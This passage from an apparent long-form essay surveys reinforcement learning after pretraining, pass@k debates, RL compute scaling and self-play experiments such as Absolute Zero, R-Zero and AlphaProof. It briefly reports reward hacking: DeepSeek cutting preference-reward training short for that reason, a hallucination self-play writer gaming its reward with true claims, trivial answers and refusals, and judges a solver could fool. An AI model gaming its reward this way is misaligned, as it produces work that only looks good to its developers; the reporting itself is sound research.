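GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1, solved 12% of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt, and o1 solved 74%. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series with GPT-4o as the base model. If so, 18 months of progress in OpenAI's leading models came from what it did after pretraining.

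DeepSeek called its model R1-Zero because the model had seen no worked examples of reasoning between pretraining and RL. During training, its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

R1-Zero is close to the test that would settle the first disagreement between Christiano and Habryka. Christiano expected end-to-end training to add at most a marginal gain, while Habryka expected a big one. In mathematics, Habryka was clearly right. But the trained model relied on a very long written chain of thought, which fits Christiano's prediction that written reasoning would remain valuable.

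R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, was hard to read and wrote poorly. DeepSeek fixed these problems in R1-Zero's successor, R1, largely by training on examples again. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of conversational examples, then ran RL with an extra reward for staying in one language. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 selected samples before a final round of RL. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, only two points more than R1-Zero, so these additions mostly improved its readability and breadth.

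In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on a model with a trillion parameters. It scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while a model about a tenth of the size reached 71.7% after 5,200. Further stages raised the larger model's score to 93.5%. The larger model also learned to structure its reasoning and check its answers without the hand-designed reward that the smaller one needed. This is slight evidence for Sutton's bitter lesson. But people still supplied the problems and reference answers, and the researchers set the format and the schedule of length limits.

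### New abilities or more reliable ones?

A model's score can rise because it has gained an ability or because it now reliably uses one it had shown only occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If a base model given hundreds of attempts can solve everything its RL-trained version can, RL has probably made the model more reliable without extending the range of problems it can solve.

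*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with their RL versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL models solved more problems when each model had one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL version did.

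RL can raise a model's average score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and RL raises its success rate on one to 90% but lowers the other to zero. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%, but the share of problems it solves within 100 attempts falls from 87% to 50%.

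A model given many attempts can also reach a correct answer by guessing. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that this makes pass@k misleading when there are few possible answers. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes. They found at least one answer with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems from an easy set and for five of six from AIME, so guessing does not explain their result. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, could extend the range of problems a model can solve when RL did not.

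Two groups soon reported the opposite. ProRL, a 2025 project led by Mingjie Liu at Nvidia, trained a model for about 2,000 steps on several subjects and found gains that lasted even with many attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues also found lasting gains when they counted an answer only if another model accepted its reasoning. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) offers one explanation for gains like those Wen's group found. In its experiment, RL helped a lot when the prompt had suppressed the model's reasoning mode, mainly by restoring that kind of reasoning. RL did not extend the range of problems the model could solve beyond what the original could solve with its reasoning mode on. That run lasted only 100 steps, so it is weak evidence about prolonged training.

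Limits on answer length can also make RL look more powerful than it is. An unfinished answer counts as wrong, so a model can score higher just by finishing sooner. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models with the reasoning models they started from. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing in time accounted for 82% of the change in scores. On problems where RL had helped at the 4,000-token limit, allowing the original models up to 64,000 tokens raised their score from 44% to 80%, above the RL models' 68% at the shorter limit.

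When the original models had enough room to finish their answers, RL mostly made them more reliable on problems they could already solve. Problems that only the RL model could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of Yang's four test sets. When Yang resampled the 144 physics problems in that group or read the answers, only 3.5% still seemed solvable only by the RL model. By Yang's main measure, a later version of ProRL improved in physics entirely because it finished more answers in time. But all 20 models started from reasoning models that had already learned from stronger ones, which may have left less for RL to add.

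The best evidence for new abilities comes from following individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked which problems a model could solve within 256 attempts as training went on. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had never solved, but a larger number became unsolvable. The total number of solvable problems therefore fell despite these gains, so a falling total does not show that RL added nothing.

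In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that RL can raise or lower a model's success over many attempts, depending on the task. After 200 steps of RL on mathematics, their models usually solved fewer mathematics problems within 1,024 attempts. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, one model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding programming problems to the training reversed the change on a programming test.

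Cheng and colleagues also classified the strategies in the answers. RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that was missing from 16 answers by the base model. Many of these strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also proved, in a simplified model, that RL can widen the range of solved problems just by making rare strategies more common.

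Researchers can more easily tell what RL has added when they also control the pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on human chess games, fine-tuned them on example reasoning, and then ran RL on puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. In larger models, the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts barely changed.

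The effect of RL also depends on the stage of training. Tang and colleagues found that the share of problems their model solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in RL and then levelled off, while the share it solved in one attempt kept rising. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL improved results with both one and 32 attempts when it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint. When the model was fine-tuned on worked solutions first, there seemed to be less left to discover through RL.

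These experiments suggest that RL mainly turns rare successes into common ones. It can also train a model to solve some problems that the base model practically never solves, especially if training starts early or the base model is weak at the task. The same training can make other problems harder for the model to solve.

For forecasting transformative AI, the difference between better reliability and new ability is smaller than it sounds. If a base model gets each step of a ten-step task right 10% of the time, it would complete the whole task once in ten billion attempts, too rarely for any pass@k experiment to detect. If RL on the separate steps raised each success rate to 95%, the model would complete the task 60% of the time. People would reasonably call that a new ability, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time.

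### How much computation goes to RL

The first reasoning models used little compute for RL by later standards. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. The paper reports that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

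*Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the technology agency Digital Applied, reports that the software company Cursor spent more computation on RL for its coding model Composer 1.5 than went into pretraining the base model. The largest developers rarely publish such figures, so outsiders can't tell whether this is typical. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind and Meta, now works mostly on RL. This is indirect evidence that the largest developers' priorities have shifted.

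RL's share of the cost may be higher than its share of the computation. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and RL only 5% to 20%, because much of the time in RL goes to generating answers. At the midpoints of these ranges, the same amount of computation costs twice as much in RL as in pretraining. A developer that divided its computation equally between the two would spend two-thirds of the money on RL.

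Shen and colleagues used their chess models to estimate how best to divide a training budget between pretraining and RL. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Models with more pretraining also improved faster during RL, and starting RL from a weakly pretrained model gave poor results. A one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same link between pretraining and gains from RL. The best share for a leading model could be quite different, but the results suggest that more RL makes good pretraining more valuable.

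Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance grows with RL. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)ᴮ).

*R* is the share of correct answers after computation *C*, *R*₀ is the starting share and *A* is the ceiling. *C*mid is the computation needed for half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and a *B* of 1. It reaches 40% at *C*mid, 56% with ten times as much computation, and just under 60% with a hundred times as much.

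Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an eight-billion-parameter model, and it accurately predicted the model's performance up to 100,000. Most changes to the training recipe affected only how fast the model approached its performance ceiling, but some changed the ceiling itself. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. A larger model also had a higher ceiling.

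These curves describe one model, one recipe and questions similar to the training data. Cheng and colleagues tested whether such forecasts also work on other subjects. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued the runs to step 350. The forecasts were good for mathematics but much less reliable for programming and planning. The run on mathematics alone kept improving at a steady rate with each doubling of computation, while the run that included programming began to level off.

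### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued in October 2025 that cheap progress from RL was nearly over. His argument has four steps:

1. RL helps mostly by teaching a model to use a longer chain of thought. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the model he took to be its base. Longer reasoning supplied 28 of the 34 points gained on hard mathematics problems, 15 of 24 on science questions and 45 of 49 on a mock AIME.
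2. In OpenAI's charts, raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times more computation for inference, or about 10,000 times more for RL.
3. Earlier estimates suggest that 100 times more pretraining, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, is worth 1,000 times more inference. RL computation would have to grow a millionfold to match it.
4. RL was a bargain only while it was small. Going from 1% to 10% of pretraining computation raises the total for training by about 9%. Once RL equals pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

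Ord concluded that further gains would have to come mainly from inference, which costs money every time someone uses the model. Powerful AI would then arrive later and cost more to run.

The research group Epoch AI agreed with much of this in *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, but made two objections. First, the price of reaching a given level of ability falls fast, so an expensive capability soon becomes cheaper. Second, the data on RL scaling are thin. Ord's second step rests on a few charts of AIME scores from one company, which had removed the numbers from the computation axis of the original o1 chart. The work by Khatri and colleagues gives another reason for caution, since a better recipe can raise the ceiling without more computation.

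A participant in another online discussion pointed out that RL can teach models tasks that rarely appear in their pretraining data. This seems to me the most important reply. Ord measured the return on a single kind of test, but a developer with ten times more computation can also train on many new kinds of work. The model might then gain a wider range of abilities even if each score improved slowly.

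The best models have kept improving quickly since Ord wrote, which is evidence against a general slowdown. His estimate for RL could still be right, because better algorithms, more inference compute and renewed progress in pretraining could all have contributed to the improvement. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed the problems that had held back its pretraining.

### At most one bit per attempt

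Ord gave a deeper reason for RL's inefficiency in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A model may write thousands of tokens or work for hours and then learn only whether it passed or failed. If it passes with probability *p*, the most information that the result can carry, on average, is the entropy

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

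| Chance of success | Information per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

The formula gives its highest value, one bit, when success and failure are equally likely. At a 1% success rate, the first term is 0.066 and the second is 0.014, for a total of 0.08 bits. Nearly every attempt fails, as expected, so most results reveal very little. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, RL gets eight millionths of a bit per token. Ord estimated that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from the same amount of computation as pretraining, which gives feedback on every token.

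Bits do not measure usefulness, though. Much of what a model learns in pretraining concerns wording and trivia, while a pass-or-fail grade concerns exactly what the developer wants. Yang cites an experiment in which RL on a single training example achieved most of the gain from a full data set. This makes sense if RL mostly selects among habits the model already has, because a few bits are enough to choose between them. Teaching the model many new facts would take far more bits.

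Research on factual questions supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that RL made models much better at recalling facts within a few attempts, but their advantage over the original models shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. RL had mostly made facts from pretraining easier to retrieve.

Developers can get more information from each attempt by choosing problems of the right difficulty. An attempt at a problem the model solves half the time provides about 12 times as much information as an attempt at one it solves 1% of the time. At a 1% success rate, 85% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct answer, and the model learns nothing from them. Khatri and colleagues therefore leave out groups in which every answer gets the same reward. Scoring each step separately would also provide more information, as would generating new problems to suit the model's current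 level.

### From checkable tasks to other work

Most jobs involve work that no program can check, so the RL route depends heavily on whether skills learned from checkable problems carry over to that work. They carry over to nearby subjects. In Yang's study, 16 of the 20 models had started from models that usually finished within the training limit. All 16 answered physics problems correctly more often after RL, although most had trained on almost no physics. The average gain was about three percentage points.

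Results are less consistent on tasks further from the training problems. Cheng and colleagues used RL to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and on many tests outside mathematics one improved while the other got worse. They attribute this to RL strengthening the strategies that work on the training problems, which helps on tasks that need the same strategies and hurts on tasks that need strategies the training has suppressed. Fine-tuning Gemma on worked solutions instead of using RL made it worse on every test outside mathematics.

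Even these tests mostly have answers that a program can check, so they are poor evidence about whether practice in algebra makes a model better at running a company or choosing a research project. R1-Zero became excellent at mathematics while its writing remained weak, which is one reason to doubt that such practice helps with other kinds of work.

To train R1 on general requests, DeepSeek replaced the checking program with models trained to predict which answers people prefer or consider safe. This extends RL to almost any task, but the training is then only as good as those models' predictions. DeepSeek used these preference rewards for just the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

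## Experiments with self-play in language models

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on mathematics problems that people had written and answered. A developer who wants ten times as much training needs many more problems, and they have to get harder as the model improves. Self-play in chess provides this challenge automatically, because the opponent is a copy of the program. Researchers have tried to do the same with language models by having one copy of a model, the setter, write problems for another, the solver.

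### One round of Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model to both propose and solve problems, with Python as the checker. Each problem is built from a short program, an input and the resulting output. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from example inputs and outputs.

A round might go like this:

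1. The setter reads a few earlier problems and an instruction to write something different. It writes a program that adds up every second number in a list, and the input 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.
2. Python runs the program twice. The system discards programs that crash, call risky packages or give two different results. This one gives 12 both times, so the problem has a reliable answer.
3. The solver sees the program and the input and makes eight attempts to predict the output. Two of them say 12.
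4. Both roles receive rewards, and reinforcement learning (RL) updates the model.

The solver gets 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. The setter's reward depends on *p*, the share of attempts that succeed:

setter's reward = 1 − *p* if 0 < *p* < 1, and 0 if *p* is 0 or 1.

Here *p* is 0.25, so the setter's reward is 0.75. It would get nothing for a problem that the solver always or never solves. As the solver improves, the setter gets less reward for familiar problems, so training pushes the setter towards harder ones.

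Zhao and colleagues used self-play to train Qwen coding models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, whose average scores on programming and mathematics tests rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. The 7-billion model's mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although its self-play used only code. Its overall average was 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for the best earlier model of that size trained on human problems.

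That comparison overstates the advantage of self-play, because the two models had different starting points. The earlier model began as Qwen's general 7-billion-parameter model and trained on 57,000 human problems. When Zhao and colleagues applied self-play to the same general model, it reached 46.8%, so human problems worked slightly better. Self-play came impressively close without using any of them.

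Training the setter also mattered less than the comparison with chess would suggest. When the setter wrote problems but never learned from its rewards, the general model's score still rose from 39.8% to 45.4%, which is 5.6 of the 7 points it gained with the full method. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice on checkable problems rather than from the setter learning to challenge the solver.

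"Zero data" refers only to the practice problems. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input, but the model had already learned to write Python from human code in pretraining. A Llama model with much weaker programming skills gained only 3.2 points.

### R-Zero and answers by majority vote

Python can settle what a program prints, but it can't settle the answer to a mathematics question written in English. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, let the solver settle it by majority vote. They trained the setter and the solver as two separate copies of one base model. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If *p* is the share of answers that agree with the majority, then

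setter's reward = 1 − 2|*p* − ½| − repetition penalty,

with a minimum of zero. The penalty grows with the share of similar questions in the same batch. Without it, the solver's final mathematics score was 3.3 points lower.

| Share of successful or agreeing attempts | Setter's reward in Absolute Zero | Setter's reward in R-Zero, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
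| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero's formula gives the highest reward when the solver's success rate is 50%, which is also where a pass-or-fail result carries the most information. The formula in Absolute Zero favours problems that the solver can only just solve. Using that formula with a majority vote would be risky, because when only one or two answers in ten agree, the answer treated as correct is little more than a guess. Huang and colleagues therefore had the setter write 8,000 questions per iteration and kept those on which three to seven of the ten answers agreed.

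In *R-Zero*, the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 42.6% to 49.1% over three iterations, and that of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 49.2% to 54.7%. Scores on general-knowledge tests also rose. But the smaller model made most of its mathematics gain in the first iteration. According to the project page, it gained 5.5 points in the first iteration, 0.4 in the second and 0.6 in the third.

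### Planted bugs

Software repair suits self-play better than English mathematics questions do, because the setter can start from a program that works. In the library example, the setter would plant the midnight error and keep a test that passes on the original program and fails on the damaged one. If the solver repaired the bug in two of eight attempts, the formula from Absolute Zero would again give the setter a reward of 0.75. Running the tests determines whether a repair counts as correct, so no vote on the answer is needed.

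*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent projects: one by Caroline Choi and colleagues that applies self-play to code repair, and Code-A1, which trains a model that writes code against a model that writes tests. A model that invents its own bugs could drift toward strange ones that no programmer would write, and repairing those might be poor preparation for fixing the bugs that real users report. The model also has to understand working software before it can break it in an interesting way, and it gets that understanding from human code.

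### AlphaProof

AlphaProof is closer to AlphaZero's design than these systems are. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it combines a pretrained language model, which suggests steps, with an AlphaZero-style search that follows the promising ones. Proofs that pass Lean's check become training data, so the next search starts with better suggestions.

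Theorem proving has no opponent, however, so the system needs a supply of problems. Hubert and colleagues started mostly from problems written by people. They used a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million statements in Lean. Even a wrong translation can be useful practice, because Lean checks the proof against the translated statement.

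When AlphaProof cannot solve a difficult problem, it also generates many variants of the problem, trains on those and then returns to the original. This is the part of AlphaProof most like self-play, and it means that the system's weights keep changing while it works on a test question.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest problem in the competition. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate geometry system, together solved four of the six problems, the first AI result at silver-medal level. According to Nature Asia (2025), Hubert and colleagues found that AlphaProof had limitations on other kinds of difficult problem. AI systems have since gone far beyond school competitions, but AlphaProof remains a clear example of how much a search-based learner can gain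 from a perfect checker.

### Pretraining without human data

In September 2026, Cowsik and colleagues removed the pretrained model as well. They started two small neural networks, a generator and a learner, with random weights and trained them only on data the generator produced.

The generator writes programs for a simple imaginary computer. Its language has eight basic instructions, such as "add one" and "move right", and ten shortcuts for common combinations. Any sequence of instructions runs, so syntax errors are impossible. Given enough time and memory, programs in this language can produce any pattern that a computer can. The learner receives only the bytes the programs print and is trained to predict the next one, as a language model does with text.

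In each round, the system runs new programs from the generator along with altered and repeated versions of earlier ones. The learner takes one training step on their output, and the generator gets a reward for each program. Rewarding it for output that is hard to predict would fail, because random bytes are as hard as possible to predict and teach nothing. Cowsik and colleagues reward learning progress instead:

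*r* = |Σ *g* × *P* × (*θ*past − *θ*now)|.

The sum runs over all the learner's weights. *θ*now is a weight's current value and *θ*past is its value halfway through the training so far. The gradient *g* measures how the learner's error on this output would change if the weight changed, and *P* scales each weight as the training algorithm does. The reward is large when learning from the output would move the weights further in the direction they have moved since that halfway point.

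Ignoring *P*, suppose the learner has only two weights, which have recently moved by 3 and 1. An output it already predicts well would push them by perhaps 0.01 and 0, for a reward of 0.03. Random bytes might push them by 1 and −3, for a reward of 0, because the two products, 3 and −3, cancel. A new pattern that builds on familiar ones might push them by 1 and 1, for a reward of 4.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on web text, images, speech, melodies, DNA and computer code, none of which it had trained on. They measured its error in bits per byte, where guessing at random costs 8, and fitted a scaling law:

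*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*).

*L* is the error after computation *C*, *E* is a floor that more computation cannot lower, and *α* sets how quickly the error above that floor shrinks. For web text, *α* was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the error above the floor. Published values for models that train directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. For C code, error fell more slowly with self-play than with direct training, with an *α* of 0.116 against 0.17.

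The error is still very high despite the fast rate of improvement. Models with one million parameters needed 5.34 bits per byte of web text, whereas an ordinary language model needs about one. Text is full of names and facts that computation alone cannot derive. Cowsik and colleagues call this contingent information and say that it must come from contact with the world, so they do not present their method as a replacement for natural data.

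The comparison with a fixed distribution of programs is more encouraging. Those programs consisted of random instructions in the same language, so the two setups differed only in whether the generator learned.

| Test data | Error with self-play, in bits per byte | Error with random programs |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| C code | 4.16 | 7.92 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 |
| 8-bit audio | 2.27 | 3.93 |
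| DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 |

The DNA data contain only eight symbols, so guessing uniformly among them takes 3 bits per symbol. The learner trained on random programs had therefore learned nothing useful about DNA beyond its alphabet. By round 512, the generator had found programs for Fibonacci numbers and for geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. A search through 164 million random programs found none of these. Training the setter made a much larger difference in this experiment than in Absolute Zero, perhaps because a randomly initialised generator starts with no information about which problems are interesting.

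Data from random grammars, which the researchers designed to have the nested structure of language, worked better than self-play on text and code but worse on images, music and speech. The self-play learner could also learn a task from examples without further training. It learned to reverse strings almost perfectly, and it began to add two numbers correctly after about eight examples.

All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, about 40,000 times fewer than the trillion-parameter model that Tang and colleagues trained with RL. The results also depended on human choices more than "zero data" suggests. Cowsik and colleagues chose the reward after trying several and tuned the training settings by checking the error on natural text and DNA, although the learner never trained on either.

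Self-play may be more useful as preparation for ordinary pretraining. A model first trained with self-play needed 320 million tokens of natural audio to finish training, compared with 496 million for one that started from random weights. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. The difference in error between the models had narrowed considerably by the end of training, and these figures exclude the computation used for self-play.

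### Why the gains stop

The mathematics score of R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model fell from 49.1% to 46.5% in the fourth iteration. A 0.6-billion-parameter model reached its best score after the first iteration, and Huang and colleagues found that larger models went through more iterations before their scores declined.

One cause is that the solver's own majority vote can reward it for wrong answers. VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* reports that 79% of the majority answers were correct in the first iteration, and that this share fell as the questions got harder. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 36, but five of the solver's ten answers are 48, three are 36 and two are something else. The vote labels 48 as correct. Since *p* is 0.5, the setter gets the highest possible reward, and the question passes the filter. If the solver's answers split the same way in training, each 48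 scores +1 and each 36 scores −1. The solver becomes less likely to give the right answer, and the next vote will probably favor 48 by a wider margin.

The problems can also become too similar. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several leading models write 1,000 tasks each without any examples, then estimated how many distinct kinds of task each set contained. DeepSeek-V4's set contained the equivalent of 12 kinds and GPT-5.5's about 11, while a collection of 175 human-written tasks contained 20. Prompting with the human collection raised the number to 29. In a small Stanford student project, *CS224R Final Report* (2025), a learned setter's problems also became too similar, and the solver learned less from them than from a fixed set of problems.

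A little human data can delay the plateau. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025) gave a system like R-Zero a sample from a collection of 232,000 human problems. The setter saw a few human problems as examples, and the solver trained on human problems alongside the invented ones. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 53.7% across nine tests with R-Zero, 55.1% with 1% of the collection, and 56.7% with 5% (about 11,600 problems). A model trained on the whole collection without self-play scored 56.0%, so self-play did roughly as well with a twentieth of the human problems.

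Some systems bring in outside information by other means. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the setter and solver use a search engine to write and answer questions. *RemoteZero* (2026) trains a model to find places in satellite images. The model's test accuracy rose from 63.2% to 71.3% over six rounds before the gains began to level off, but it kept improving when the researchers doubled the pool of data with each version. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a 2026 conference presentation, argues that lasting self-play needs both outside information and a model whose capacity grows, and these results fit that argument.

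Not every system stalls after three iterations. *MM-Zero* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model for images and text whose average score rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three iterations and reached 56.6% after five. Five iterations are too few to tell whether the model avoids the plateau or reaches it later.

### Attempts to work without a checker

*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang et al., 2026) tests self-play on detecting false claims about a document, a task with no ready-made checker. One copy of the model writes a false claim and another tries to spot it. The writer earns a higher reward the less often the detector succeeds, as long as the detector sometimes does.

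The writer model soon learned to write true claims, because the system labelled everything it wrote as false and rewarded it when the detector correctly accepted a true claim. Yang and colleagues then rewarded only claims that left out the known correct answer or introduced names missing from the document. The writer switched to trivial answers and refusals, which meet the first condition without saying anything false, so the researchers added a penalty for those too. The detectors eventually improved, but only with human-labelled examples, known answers and a new rule for each exploit.

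Research reports are even harder to grade, because there is no correct answer to compare them with. In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), one model both writes the reports and grades them. As a grader, it chooses criteria such as the quality of the evidence, and it gets rewards for criteria that lead to reports with consistent conclusions. A fixed program outside the model limits which criteria it may choose. Zhu and colleagues say the reports improved on several benchmarks, but they acknowledge that consistent conclusions can be wrong. A model could repeat the same mistake in every report and still get a high reward as a grader.

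*J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the setter and solver, using a prepared set of answer pairs in which one answer is preferred. Whether this can work for long depends on how easily the solver can fool the judge. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. GPT-5.1 preferred the better answer 54% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 36%, which is below chance. Both reached about 75% when given written criteria, but a solver trained against such a judge would still have many mistakes to exploit.

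### How the conditions differ from board games

| | Go and chess | Self-play with Python or Lean | Self-play with a vote or a model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides the result | The rules of the game | A program | The model's own answers or judgements |
| What keeps practice at the right level | An equally strong opponent | The setter's reward or a supply of human problems | The setter's reward |
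| What happens to a mistake both copies make | It can survive until an outside opponent exploits it | The checker rejects it | Training can reinforce it |
| Usual starting point | Random weights | A pretrained model | A pretrained model |

Self-play in language models has worked best where a program can judge the result, as the rules do in a game. KataGo's games of Go against itself failed to expose a mistake that both players shared, but the winner under the rules was always correct. If a majority vote is used to judge the result instead, it can select a wrong answer.

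The experiments are also much smaller than those in games. R-Zero's best model peaked after 45 training steps, while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its short run. The self-play models with published results here mostly have 14 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models declined later in R-Zero and gained more in Absolute Zero. The plateaus are therefore good evidence against voting as a reward, but weak evidence about what a leading developer could achieve with a good checker and far more computation.

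Another difference would remain even with more computation. A Go program practises the game it will later play, whereas a setter and solver can steadily improve at puzzles that have little to do with the work people want done. Noticing this requires a test from outside the training loop.

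## How the most capable systems of 2026 are built

The leading systems of 2026 combine the two routes and use far more computation than the published experiments on scaffolds or self-play. Between September and November, systems of this kind settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Both sides of the debate can cite these results as evidence, because the systems were heavily trained and some used thousands of copies working together.

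### The usual recipe

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish little about how they train their best models. What they have disclosed, together with fuller reports from Chinese companies, fits a common recipe:

1. pretraining on a very large body of mostly human-made data;
2. heavy reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks whose results a program can check, including long tasks in which the model uses tools;
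3. a scaffold that gives the finished model tools, memory and a large budget for inference;
4. for some of the hardest problems, many copies of the model working at once.

Developers can use one RL system to train models for different kinds of work. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Jerry Tworek said that the same RL system had helped train ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and a model that came second in a programming contest after writing code for nearly ten hours. This suggests that the method is general, but it is weaker evidence that practice in mathematics improved the other two models, since OpenAI could have trained each one on its own tasks.

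The olympiad model also needed a lot of inference. OpenAI's Sheryl Hsu told Scientific American that towards the end of the project the team increased the model's thinking time from minutes to hours, with surprising gains.

### Training a model inside its scaffold

A developer can train a model in the same scaffold that customers will use. In the library example, each training attempt would start the coding agent on a copy of the lending program, with the usual commands, error messages and limits. Everything the model writes and the scaffold returns goes into one record. When an attempt succeeds, training usually reinforces only the model's own tokens, because the model has to respond to the scaffold's text but never has to write it. After enough attempts, the weights are adapted to this scaffold's search command, its way of editing files and the wording of its errors.

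Memory is one ability that can move from the scaffold's software into the model's weights. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so many scaffolds compress the history when it gets too long, often by having the model write a summary and deleting the rest. When Hu and colleagues added compression to a simple scaffold around already trained models, scores fell. *Building more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the first model OpenAI trained to use compression to continue a single task across several context windows.

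Suppose the model fixing the library bug finds that the program stores due dates as midnight, but leaves this out of its summary. The next stretch of work begins without that information, the tests fail, and training makes similar summaries less likely. The model thus learns what to keep when it compresses its work, though the scaffold still controls when that happens.

Gundlach and colleagues speculated that Anthropic trains Claude inside Claude Code, and they point out that Anthropic can also change Claude Code to suit abilities that only Anthropic can study from the inside. If it does both, Claude would perform less well in another scaffold, and Claude Code would be less useful with another model. Adding those two losses would count the shared part twice.

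### Teams of agents

The largest publicly known team of agents to work on a single mathematical problem studied the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the resulting proof that smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof within 88 hours, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

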